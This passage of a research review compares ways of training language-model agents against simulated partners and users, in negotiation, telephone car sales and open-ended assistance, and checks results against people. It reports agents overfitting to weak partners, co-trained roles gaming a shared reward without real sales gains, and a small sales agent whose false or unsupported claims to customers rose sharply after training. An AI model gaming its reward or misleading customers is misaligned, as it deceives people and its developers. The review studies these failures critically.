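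The best evidence of a gap comes from the 9B agent trained with the frozen Qwen model. It earned a return of 0.68 with that partner but only 0.29 and 0.19 with the unseen models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are probably tougher opponents than an untrained 9B model, but higher returns against them are possible, since the DeepSeek-trained agent earned more than 0.5 from each. Much of what the Qwen-trained agent learned therefore seems to work only on its weak training partner. But Wang and colleagues did not score the untrained Qwen models in this game, so it is unclear how much of the gap existed before training. The table also covers only finished agents, so it cannot show whether returns with unseen partners fell during training.

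Co-training did not always remove the gap. The second 9B agent earned 0.79 with its training partner, but 0.63 and 0.57 with the unseen models. The first agent had no such gap, perhaps because it usually conceded.

At 9 billion parameters, a partner's capability seems to matter more than whether it changes during training. Switching the frozen partner from Qwen to DeepSeek raised the return with GLM-5.2 from 0.29 to 0.52, and co-training raised it further to 0.56 and 0.63. At 4 billion parameters, however, a frozen DeepSeek partner helped little, while the co-trained agents did clearly better with both unseen models. A small agent may learn more from a partner that starts at its own level and improves with it.

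### Failure against a copy

Wang and colleagues treat a low score in self-play, where an agent negotiates with a copy of itself, as a sign that the agent exploited its training partner. Another possible reason can be seen in a simpler game, in which two players each demand a share of 10 points. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

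If two agents are splitting 10 points and a frozen opponent always demands 3, the best response is to demand 7. This also works against any opponent who demands less than 3, so the agent may do as well after release as in training. But two copies of the agent demand 14 points between them and get nothing. The agent fails in self-play because it bargains hard, even though it hasn't learned anything peculiar to one opponent.

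A good self-play score doesn't show that an agent will do well against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper draws every game against its copy but loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

Self-play also gets harder as the agent becomes a tougher negotiator, while a held-out model stays the same. Even models not specially trained for the game can do worse with copies of themselves than with another model. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached agreement in 75.3 per cent of games with itself and 84.4 per cent with GLM-5.2.

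Some of the failures could still come from overfitting. If the training partner always confirmed a deal first, the agent may have learned to wait for the confirmation, and two copies would then wait for each other. Two agents that both refuse to concede would also fail to reach a deal, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell which happened. The transcripts could be, because copies waiting for confirmation would have agreed on a division, while copies refusing to concede would not.

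Self-play is the right test if the same agent will represent both sides after release, such as when buyers and sellers use the same product. If the agent will negotiate with people or other companies' models, its performance with partners held out of training is more relevant.

### Selling cars by telephone

In the second task of *IB-RL*, an agent phones someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The sales agent and the simulated customer both began with supervised training on about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls. For reinforcement learning, the researchers created 3,000 customer profiles with details such as budget, concerns and patience.

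DeepSeek V4 Pro judged both roles by different criteria. The sales agent earned most of its reward from the outcome of the call. The customer earned its reward for behaving realistically, so it had no incentive either to give in or to refuse. The customer's weights were updated half as often as the agent's, at a tenth of the learning rate.

When the two roles shared one reward instead of having separate ones, they developed habits that raised the shared score without improving real sales, and success with held-out customers fell from 89.6 to 38.0 per cent. Without the older saved partners and the slower customer updates, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations, and its messages became repetitive templates.

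For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, and each agent made three independent calls to every customer. The headline figure is the percentage of customers with at least one successful call, so it is much higher than the success rate of a single call. The paper also gives the percentages of customers with at least two and with three successful calls. The average of the three percentages is the success rate per call. For the co-trained agent, this is (89.6 + 63.2 + 23.8) / 3 = 58.9 per cent.

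| 9B sales agent | At least one success in three calls | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 62.8 | 29.9 |
| Frozen Qwen 9B customer | 78.8 | 42.9 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro customer | 84.6 | 52.9 |
| Three frozen customer models | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| Co-trained customer | 89.6 | 58.9 |

The co-trained agent beat the best agent with a frozen customer by 6 points per call, a statistically significant difference. The significance test accounts for variation between customers but not between training runs. The table also contains only held-out scores, so readers cannot tell how far each agent fell from its training score. Co-training may have helped by preventing overfitting or by providing a better customer, since the frozen customers received no training in realism during the run. Freezing the finished co-trained customer and training a new sales agent against it could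 distinguish these explanations. If the new agent did equally well, the customer's quality would be enough to explain the gain.

The agent that trained with a pool of three frozen models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model) reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for the agent that trained with DeepSeek alone, even though a pool might be expected to prevent overfitting to any one model. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from two of the models interfered with what it learned from the third, and conclude that training with varied partners cannot replace training with a partner that gradually changes.

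This is weak evidence against variety in general. The pool-trained agent was only 1.4 points better than the supervised model it started from, so it had learned very little that could transfer, which looks more like a failure to learn than overfitting. There was also only one run, and a longer one or one with different settings might have worked.

For the 4B agents, co-training raised success in at least one of three calls to 53.4 per cent, from 37.2 per cent with a frozen Qwen customer. But the rate at which GPT-5.5 judged the agent's claims to be false or unsupported also rose, from 9.7 to 28.6 per cent. Among the larger agents, this rate was 8.5 per cent for the co-trained agent and 9.9 per cent for the DeepSeek-trained one.

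Two people read 200 of the conversations, and each agreed in 92 per cent of cases with the simulator's record of whether the customer had consented. This supports how the researchers counted successes, but it cannot show whether real customers would have consented, because none took part in the test calls.

### A buyer that held up with other sellers

Training against a frozen opponent does not always produce an agent that depends on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a frozen copy of itself. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. For a completed deal, the reward was

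(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

so buying at the seller's cost earned 1 and paying the whole budget earned 0. Walking away also earned 0, and offering more than the budget cost the buyer 1 point. The training program intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from that particular mistake.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between iterations 12 and 20, it bargained so hard that the seller often refused to deal. It then moderated its offers and later lowered them again, but this time about 90 per cent of the feasible negotiations ended in a deal. In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid $56. The trained one opened at $10 and paid $30, for a reward of (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79.

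Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products, first with the training seller and then with GPT-5.4, which it had never met.

| Buyer | Training seller | GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B before training | 0.013 | −0.274 |
| Qwen 30B after training | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer's reward is 0.36 higher with the training seller than with GPT-5.4, but the gap was already 0.29 before training. Training raised the reward by 0.75 with the training seller and by 0.68 with GPT-5.4, so about 90 per cent of the improvement carried over. Part of that improvement came from learning to stay within the budget, which the untrained buyer had exceeded in 10 per cent of negotiations with the training seller and 32 per cent with GPT-5.4. Without the penalties for exceeding the budget, the improvements are about 0.65 with the training seller and 0.36 with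 GPT-5.4, so only 55 per cent carried over.

Most of the remaining shortfall probably comes from GPT-5.4 being a tougher seller. GPT-5.4 as a buyer had no training against the Qwen seller, yet its reward also fell by more than half when it faced the GPT-5.4 seller. The trained buyer's reward fell by a slightly smaller proportion. These results give little sign of overfitting, although the score of 0.408 may be too high, because the paper reports deals in 75 per cent of these negotiations and an average share of 0.408 in completed deals, which would imply a reward of about 0.31.

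The buyer also did well with hostile sellers. It earned 0.695 from a seller that begged, 0.499 from one that insulted it and 0.117 from one that refused nearly every offer. The untrained model lost points on average with all three. However, these sellers used the same model as the training seller, with an extra paragraph in the prompt, so the tests changed the opponent's manner more than its underlying habits. The GPT-5.4 test is therefore better evidence of transfer.

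This buyer's results also show why an agreement rate can be misleading. It closed 92 per cent of deals with its training seller and 75 per cent with GPT-5.4, an unseen seller, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed about 91 per cent with both. The trained buyer therefore transferred worse than GPT-5.4 in completed deals, even though it earned more than twice as much reward with the unseen seller.

### Rivals that were missing from training

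An agent can train with several opponents and still be unprepared for competition. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers and shippers negotiate transport prices. One carrier was a small neural network that exchanged prices without language. It was trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, each with one of five opponents, and received a higher reward the closer the final price came to its target.

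In the market, nine carriers negotiated with all the shippers at once. An algorithm then matched each shipper with at most one carrier, assuming that shippers prefer the cheapest deal and carriers the most lucrative. A carrier could therefore agree on a good price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival, which had never happened in training.

The network won a job in 62 per cent of negotiations with nine shippers, but in only 16 per cent with seven. With seven shippers, at most seven of the nine carriers could find work, but the average success rate across carriers could still have been as high as 78 per cent.

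This failure also occurred without reinforcement learning. An untrained carrier that chose its offers by searching over possible prices fell from 69 to 23 per cent. Neither carrier allowed for being undercut by a rival. A simple rule-based carrier won jobs in more than 90 per cent of negotiations in both markets, but its prices were so low that it lost money on average.

The five training opponents exposed the network to some variety in how shippers bargain, but not to other carriers, so its failure differs from overfitting to one opponent's replies. A cross-simulator test that changed only the shipper's bargaining style would probably not have revealed this failure, because the network lost its jobs after the negotiations had ended.

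de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also trained a second network in small markets with one or two rival carriers. It won a job in 92 per cent of negotiations however many shippers there were. But it earned an average of only $36 per negotiation in the seven-shipper market, compared with $41 for the network that had trained alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers attribute its low earnings to an input that describes how the agent's other negotiations are going. The input never changed during training, so the network had no chance to learn when it could afford to hold out for more.

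## Whether gains against simulated users carry over to people

Most of the trained agents described so far were tested only with simulated users. An agent that does well with a second simulator may still be no better for people, so experiments in which people use the trained agent provide stronger evidence. Few such experiments exist, and the best controlled is by Suh and colleagues, who trained general assistants for open-ended conversation.

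### One assistant and four simulated users

The training runs in the main experiment differed only in the simulated user. Each run started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same judges, scoring instructions and learning algorithm. All four simulators were versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The basic role-played user was the general model, prompted to act as a person with a given intent. A second simulator used the same prompt but opened each conversation with a real person's message to a chatbot. A third also opened with a real message and was given a random persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user or one who often makes typos. The fine-tuned user was trained on the WildChat conversations and also started from real opening messages, so it differed from the basic role-played user in both its opening messages and its later ones.

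The basic role-played user and the fine-tuned user were about equally good to train against, judged by training return alone. The judges' average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the basic role-played user, and from 60.9 to 82.5 with the fine-tuned user.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They randomly assigned each participant to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. The participant picked a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At every turn the participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a tie counting as half a win.

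| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-played user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the untrained assistant | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the basic role-played user | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the basic role-played user raised the judges' score by 20 points but had no measurable effect on people's preference. The interval includes both a small gain and a small loss. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a measurable but modest improvement, with people still preferring the untrained assistant's reply about two times in five.

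People liked the role-play-trained assistant no less than the untrained one, so the result does not show a held-out decline. But an assistant that improved for people early in training and then fell back to where it started would also have a final win rate near 50 per cent. People used only the finished assistants, and the published training curves cover each assistant only with its own simulator, so neither shows whether this happened. The transfer gap also can't be calculated from these figures, because the win rate and the judges' score are on different scales.

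The flat result may be partly due to the judges, the two language models that scored the training conversations. They could have rewarded qualities that people don't value. Participants often described the role-play-trained assistant's replies as thorough and polished, but also as stiff and heavy with bullet points, and some preferred the untrained assistant because it got straight to the point. But flawed judges alone cannot explain why people preferred one trained assistant to the other, since both trained with the same judges. That difference must come from the simulated user, or from how the judges' flaws interacted with it.

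It is less clear which feature of the simulated user mattered. People never tried the assistants trained with real opening messages or personas, so the human study cannot separate the benefit of a real opening from that of fine-tuning.

The side-by-side format also has a drawback. The two assistants shared one conversation, built from the replies the participant chose, so neither conducted its own. One assistant could benefit from the answer to a useful question the other had asked, and the participant could discard a bad reply. The study measured which reply people preferred at each point, so an assistant that leads people astray over several turns might do better in it than in ordinary use.

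### The same assistants with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also had every assistant talk to every simulator, and to a held-out simulator that they fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, most of which were with newer OpenAI models. The table shows how many points higher each assistant scored than the untrained assistant, on a 100-point scale.

| Simulated user in training | Gain with that user | Gain with the held-out user | Share carried over |
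|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 20.0 | 11.9 | 60% |
| Role-played, real opening | 23.5 | 13.6 | 58% |
| Role-played, real opening and personas | 20.7 | 15.7 | 76% |
| Fine-tuned | 21.6 | 21.7 | 100% |

For the three role-played users this is a widening gap. For the fine-tuned user the gap did not widen at all.

Testing with the held-out user somewhat favours the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, because both users came from the same website by the same method. Yet that assistant also scored highest with all three role-played users, which it had not trained with. With the basic role-played user it scored 88.7, against 88.5 for the assistant trained with that user.

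The four trained assistants scored within 1.1 points of each other when tested with the basic role-played user, but were almost 10 points apart with the held-out user. A developer who tested only with the basic user would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that people preferred. Schatzmann and colleagues had the same problem with their simplest simulated user in 2005.

The held-out simulator ranked the two assistants in the human study correctly, but it exaggerated the improvement from role-play training. In tests with this simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 11.9 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no difference. The scores apparently came from the same two judges used in training, so the assistant may still have benefited from what it had learned about what they score highly.

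The choice of simulator seemed to matter more as conversations went on. Suh and colleagues tested two assistants with the fine-tuned user playing the person. Both scored lower in longer conversations, but the assistant trained with real openings and role-play fell faster than the one trained with the fine-tuned user. The averages at each length come from different conversations, however, and people with harder requests may talk for longer. The human study avoids this problem because everyone stayed for at least five turns. In that study, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to increase from turn to turn, although the intervals for single turns are wide.

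### WildBench, personas and larger simulators

Testing with people is expensive, so most of the comparisons use WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Three language models that took no part in training then check the reply against a list of about eleven requirements written for that conversation. One assistant beats another on a conversation if its reply meets more of the requirements.

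| Training method | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.1 |
| Basic role-played user | 55.4 ± 2.7 | 53.6 |
| Role-played, real opening | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 56.6 |
| Role-played, real opening and personas | 61.3 ± 2.7 | 57.7 |
| The same, played by Qwen3 14B | 60.0 ± 2.7 | 57.5 |
| The same, played by Qwen3 32B | 63.3 ± 2.7 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned user, 7B | 67.9 ± 2.6 | 60.7 |
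| Fine-tuned user, 14B | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuned user, 32B | 75.0 ± 2.4 | 64.8 |
| Single replies, no simulated user | 67.9 ± 2.6 | 61.0 |

The assistants rank in the same order on WildBench as in the human study, but the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user is larger on WildBench. WildBench and the fine-tuned user both draw on WildChat, so this assistant was trained on imitations of the people who wrote the test questions. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user had no real WildChat messages in its training. Participants in the human study came from Prolific, so the 58.1 per cent there is better evidence of transfer than the 68.4 per cent on WildBench.

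Personas helped less than their place in the table suggests. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained with the basic role-played user 55.2 per cent of the time (± 2.8). The assistant trained with both real openings and personas beat the one trained with real openings alone only 51.0 per cent of the time (± 2.8), which could be chance. Most of the improvement within role-play therefore came from the real first message. Personas may do more for robustness than for the quality of a single reply, because they raised the share of the gain that carried over to the held-out simulator.

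Suh and colleagues' results support a difference of degree in how much fine-tuned and role-played simulators benefit from a larger model, although they conclude that only the fine-tuned one improves and suggest that the two differ fundamentally in this respect. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the requirements met by 3.3 points with the fine-tuned user and by 1.7 points with the Qwen3 role-played user. The assistant trained with the larger role-played user also won 53.3 per cent (± 2.7) of direct comparisons against the one trained with the smaller version, which narrowly excludes chance. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters brought no significant gain with the fine-tuned user. The table does clearly show that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on real users was a better training partner than a role-played one more than four times its size.

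These margins cover variation between conversations but not between training runs, since each simulator was used for only one run per starting model. A repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant is somewhat reassuring, because the four main simulators came out in the same order, with win rates over the untrained assistant from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. Both assistants are very small by current standards, and a larger one would start with many of the habits these two had to learn.

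The improvement was also confined to certain tasks. Compared with the basic role-played user, training with the fine-tuned user raised the score for requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The resulting assistant also did not do significantly better than the untrained one on requirements about correct numbers or code. Training with a simulated user apparently improved how the assistant responded to people, but not its ability to solve problems. The human study used only writing tasks, where the benefit on WildBench was greatest, so its results probably overstate the method's benefit across all tasks.

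Suh and colleagues trained the assistant in the last row of the table without a simulated user, by having it write single replies to real conversations from the logs. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 role-played user and tied with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned user (49.3 per cent, ± 2.8). WildBench suits this assistant because it also asks for one reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. People did not compare the two, so it is an open question whether training on simulated conversations improved on training on the logs alone.

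A later paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also uses WildBench to compare 1.5-billion-parameter assistants trained with different simulators. It reports the highest average for the assistant trained with its own simulator. These scores are again for single replies to written instructions.

### A chatbot with real users in 2017

*The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) compared a dialogue system's simulated scores with about 3,000 ratings from the public. The system was an entry in the Amazon Alexa Prize, a competition for systems that chat about subjects such as films, sport and politics. It had 22 components that each proposed a reply, and an agent that chose among them. Users rated each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended.

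The simulator had learned from about 500,000 recorded exchanges, and it reused recorded conversations instead of writing messages. It sorted them into 60 categories by what the user's last message did (ten types), its sentiment (three) and whether it was generic (two). Each time the agent made a choice, the simulator predicted the next category and picked a recorded conversation from it at random, so a simulated user could switch from one real person's conversation to another's. A separate network, trained on 200,000 ratings that paid annotators gave to single replies, supplied the reward.

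Training in the simulator started from a supervised policy that had learned to predict the annotators' ratings. The table compares the simulator-trained policy with that supervised policy and four alternatives. A higher (less negative) return is better.

| Policy | Return in the simulator | Users' rating, first test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (starting point) | −6.46 | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Trained in the simulator | −6.54 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |
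| Trained on logged conversations and user ratings | −7.30 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Trained on logs with a learned reward | −10.19 | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Hand-written rules | −11.33 | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Regression on logged exchanges | −24.19 | 2.74 ± 0.21 |

Serban and colleagues had warned that the policy trained in the simulator might overfit to it, and that its simulated score might be too high. Instead, training left the simulated return unchanged, while people rated the trained policy 0.35 points above its starting point. The simulator was somewhat useful for training but predicted people's ratings poorly. In simulation, the supervised policy scored level with the best policy, but users gave it the second-lowest rating.

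The simulator-trained policy's advantage with people was not stable either. In two further tests, Serban and colleagues compared it with the policy trained on logged conversations and user ratings. The simulator-trained policy scored 2.92 against 3.06 in one test and 3.06 against 3.03 in the other. Weighting all three tests by their precision gives a difference of almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.13. Neither of the further tests included the supervised policy, so the evidence for improvement over the starting point comes from the first test alone.

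### Guessing games with five students

A negative transfer gap, in which a model scores higher with people than with a simulated user, can look like a success. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gap for its trained models. The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several interactive tasks, using a larger Qwen model as the user, and normally tested them with GPT-4o as the user. People replaced GPT-4o in two guessing games. In one, the model asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of, and in the other, it reconstructs the hidden story behind a puzzling scene.

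The 4-billion-parameter model correctly guessed 25 of 41 things with GPT-4o and 32 with people. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 23 to 32. In the story game, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 out of 1.

The people were five doctoral students in computer science who knew the answers. GPT-4o replied only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The students were told not to give the answer away, but they sometimes added hints, such as "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". These hints made the task easier than it was with GPT-4o, which is enough to explain the higher scores. The untrained model, which identified 20 of the 41 with GPT-4o, might have gained as much from the hints, but it was not tested with people, so the comparison does not measure how much training improved performance with them. Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary.

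*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) criticises the test for having only five participants and for using a simplified procedure that could leak answers. It trains assistants with simulated users who leave out part of what they want. Its own tests with people measure both the quality of the result and the burden of the interaction. The burden matters because an assistant can improve its results by asking so many questions that people would rather do without it.

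The main evidence of transfer in *UserRL* is from one simulator to another. With GPT-4o playing the user, the smaller model's average score over eight tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.53, although a different model had played the user during reinforcement learning. However, the smaller model had some earlier exposure to GPT-4o, which played both sides of the dialogues used for its initial fine-tuning. Such results also depend on which model plays the user. *MIMESIS* tested an agent trained by the *UserRL* method, and in one environment it scored 45.2 with GPT-5.6 as the user and 8.7 with Kimi K3. In another environment, the two scores were within a point of each other.

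### When transfer to people has appeared

People have benefited most clearly when the agent needed facts from them. The restaurant agents of Shi and colleagues and of Kreyssig and colleagues, some of which did badly with held-out simulators, succeeded with most of the people who tried them. Learning to ask for the price range and the area helps an agent with almost any user. In open-ended writing, success depends on how a particular person reacts to a draft. Gains there carried over to people when the simulator had learned from real users' messages, but not when it was a general model with a basic prompt. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied the type of task and the type of simulator together.

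People did not find a trained agent significantly worse than its own starting point in any of these experiments. The clearest held-out declines, in *LOGIGEN* and in the neural-simulator runs of Kreyssig and colleagues, appeared with simulated users. Declines may be rarer with people, or hardly anyone may have tested for them. Kreyssig and colleagues did, but the difference they found between two stages of training was within the margin of error. The human study by Yu and colleagues instead examines whether changing the simulated user helps. The experiments described here include no before-and-after comparison with people for negotiating agents or for customer-service agents built on language models.

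## How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers have rarely tested trained agents with people, but several groups have compared simulated users with real ones. Their comparisons show which behaviors of a simulated user an agent could learn to rely on.

### Cooperation, patience and praise

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

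In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identifying details, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". Later the participant could not say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in complete sentences. Asked for the same details, it gave the name and ZIP code, said it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all the tasks, 29.0 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent.

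Simulated customers also tend to provide more information at once. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that trains with such a customer gets little practice asking for missing details or working with partial ones.

In an airline task, a simulated user was more patient than a human participant. After the agent opened the wrong booking, the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". The simulated user, GPT-4o, apologised instead and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said did not match the trip. With a customer this patient, the agent loses little by making slow progress. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of finding the right booking on each attempt. It succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time with a customer who allows three attempts, but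 50 per cent of the time with one who leaves after the first mistake.

The evidence is weaker on patience than on style. The researchers counted emotional or accusatory words in all customer messages, not just replies to errors, so the counts don't isolate how customers react when something goes wrong.

Participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18 per cent, but it rated task completion slightly lower. When ratings serve as the reward, generous ones can also slow learning by giving every attempt the same score, because GRPO learns nothing from attempts that score the same.

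### Customers who abandon their goal

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simulated customer that is instructed to seek a refund but accepts store credit when the agent offers it.

An agent would learn to offer store credit if it were rewarded for the customer's agreement. If the reward instead depended on reaching the outcome in the instructions, the agent would lose it by doing what the customer agreed to.

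Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, played the user, and sorted the failures they found:

| Failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Forgetting or confusing parts of the goal | 33 |
| Contradicting the instructions, such as inventing card details | 23 |
| Ending the conversation too early, or never ending it | 21 |
| Running out of turns before raising every request | 12 |
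| Fixing on one part of the goal at the expense of the rest | 11 |

Larger models also failed to follow their goals fully. When Mehri and colleagues split each goal into separate requirements and preferences, simulators with up to 72 billion parameters failed on 10 to 40 per cent of them. The success rate rose by up to 5.4 percentage points when, before each reply, the simulator was shown an updated list of what it had and hadn't done. Further training raised it by up to 14.1 points.

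Real customers forget requests and settle for less, so a simulated user that always keeps to its goal may be unrealistic. The danger in training is that a simulated user may compromise in response to different things than people do.

### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* combines its measurements into a User-Sim Index (USI), the unweighted average of six parts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the top-ranked of the 31 models. The last column gives a realistic ceiling, based on comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

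| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition and punctuation | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How many details the user gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
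| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate at five levels of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Marks given to the same conversations | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **USI** | | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The first four parts use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and H is the human rate, then

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. The score for each part is the average of its behaviours' scores.

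For outcome calibration, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level they take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, then average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The result is the *expected calibration error*. DeepSeek-V3.1 has an error of 0.119, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.119) = 88.1. The score for ratings is 100 minus the average difference between the model's marks and people's, as a percentage of the scale. DeepSeek-V3.1's index is therefore

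(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

Ratings measure how well the model would serve as a judge, so the index mixes two roles that a developer can assign to different models. The Dice coefficient also exaggerates small differences in rare behaviours. In a follow-up test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8 per cent of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0. The difference in politeness was far larger, with GPT-5-mini polite in 44 per cent of its messages and people in 11 per cent, but the score was higher, at 40.

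GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 per cent of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. The choice of simulated user can therefore inflate an agent's benchmark score by up to 14 points without any training. GPT-5.2 did worse with the four models fine-tuned to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, so a low success rate does not show that a simulated user is realistic.

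The human baseline also only approximates the behavior of real customers. Participants were playing a part and may have misread instructions that a real customer would not need. But the researchers used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions, which probably removed some of the confusion that real customers show.

More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. In OpenAI's GPT series, the index tended to rise with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Other families showed no such trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

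The fine-tuned models also scored poorly, between 46.9 and 67.2, although Suh and colleagues found a fine-tuned user better to train with than a role-played one. The tasks may explain the difference. A *τ-bench* customer must follow detailed instructions over many turns, whereas the users in Suh and colleagues' experiment had only a general intent.

### Where simulation underestimates the agent

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers don't make every task easier. They used GPT-4o as the agent and first varied only the model that played the customer in *τ-bench*'s 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer were in between.

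They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and taking three tasks at each possible success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent), so the simulated average is 50 per cent by construction. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also found that agents do better on average with simulated users, though the difference there was larger.

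The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

The conclusion about the hardest tasks is less secure because the way they were selected biases the result towards it. A simulated success rate of zero can't be an overestimate, and some of these tasks may have failed all five runs by bad luck. A task with a true success rate of 30 per cent would do so 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the difference remains. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reduces this problem by averaging over all its simulators to set a task's difficulty,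 but it reports only an overall calibration error, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding. A limit at zero can't explain the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks, but that result is based on only three tasks.

Both groups of researchers found simulated customers about two to three times as likely as people to be polite in a given message. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes simulated customers as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers and people write a similar number of words per message. Both findings could be right if people mix very short messages with long ones and simulated customers write messages of medium length.

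Conversations with people and with the simulator also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0 per cent of those with the simulator. An agent trained with the simulator would therefore get more practice at avoiding its own errors than at recovering from a customer's misunderstanding.

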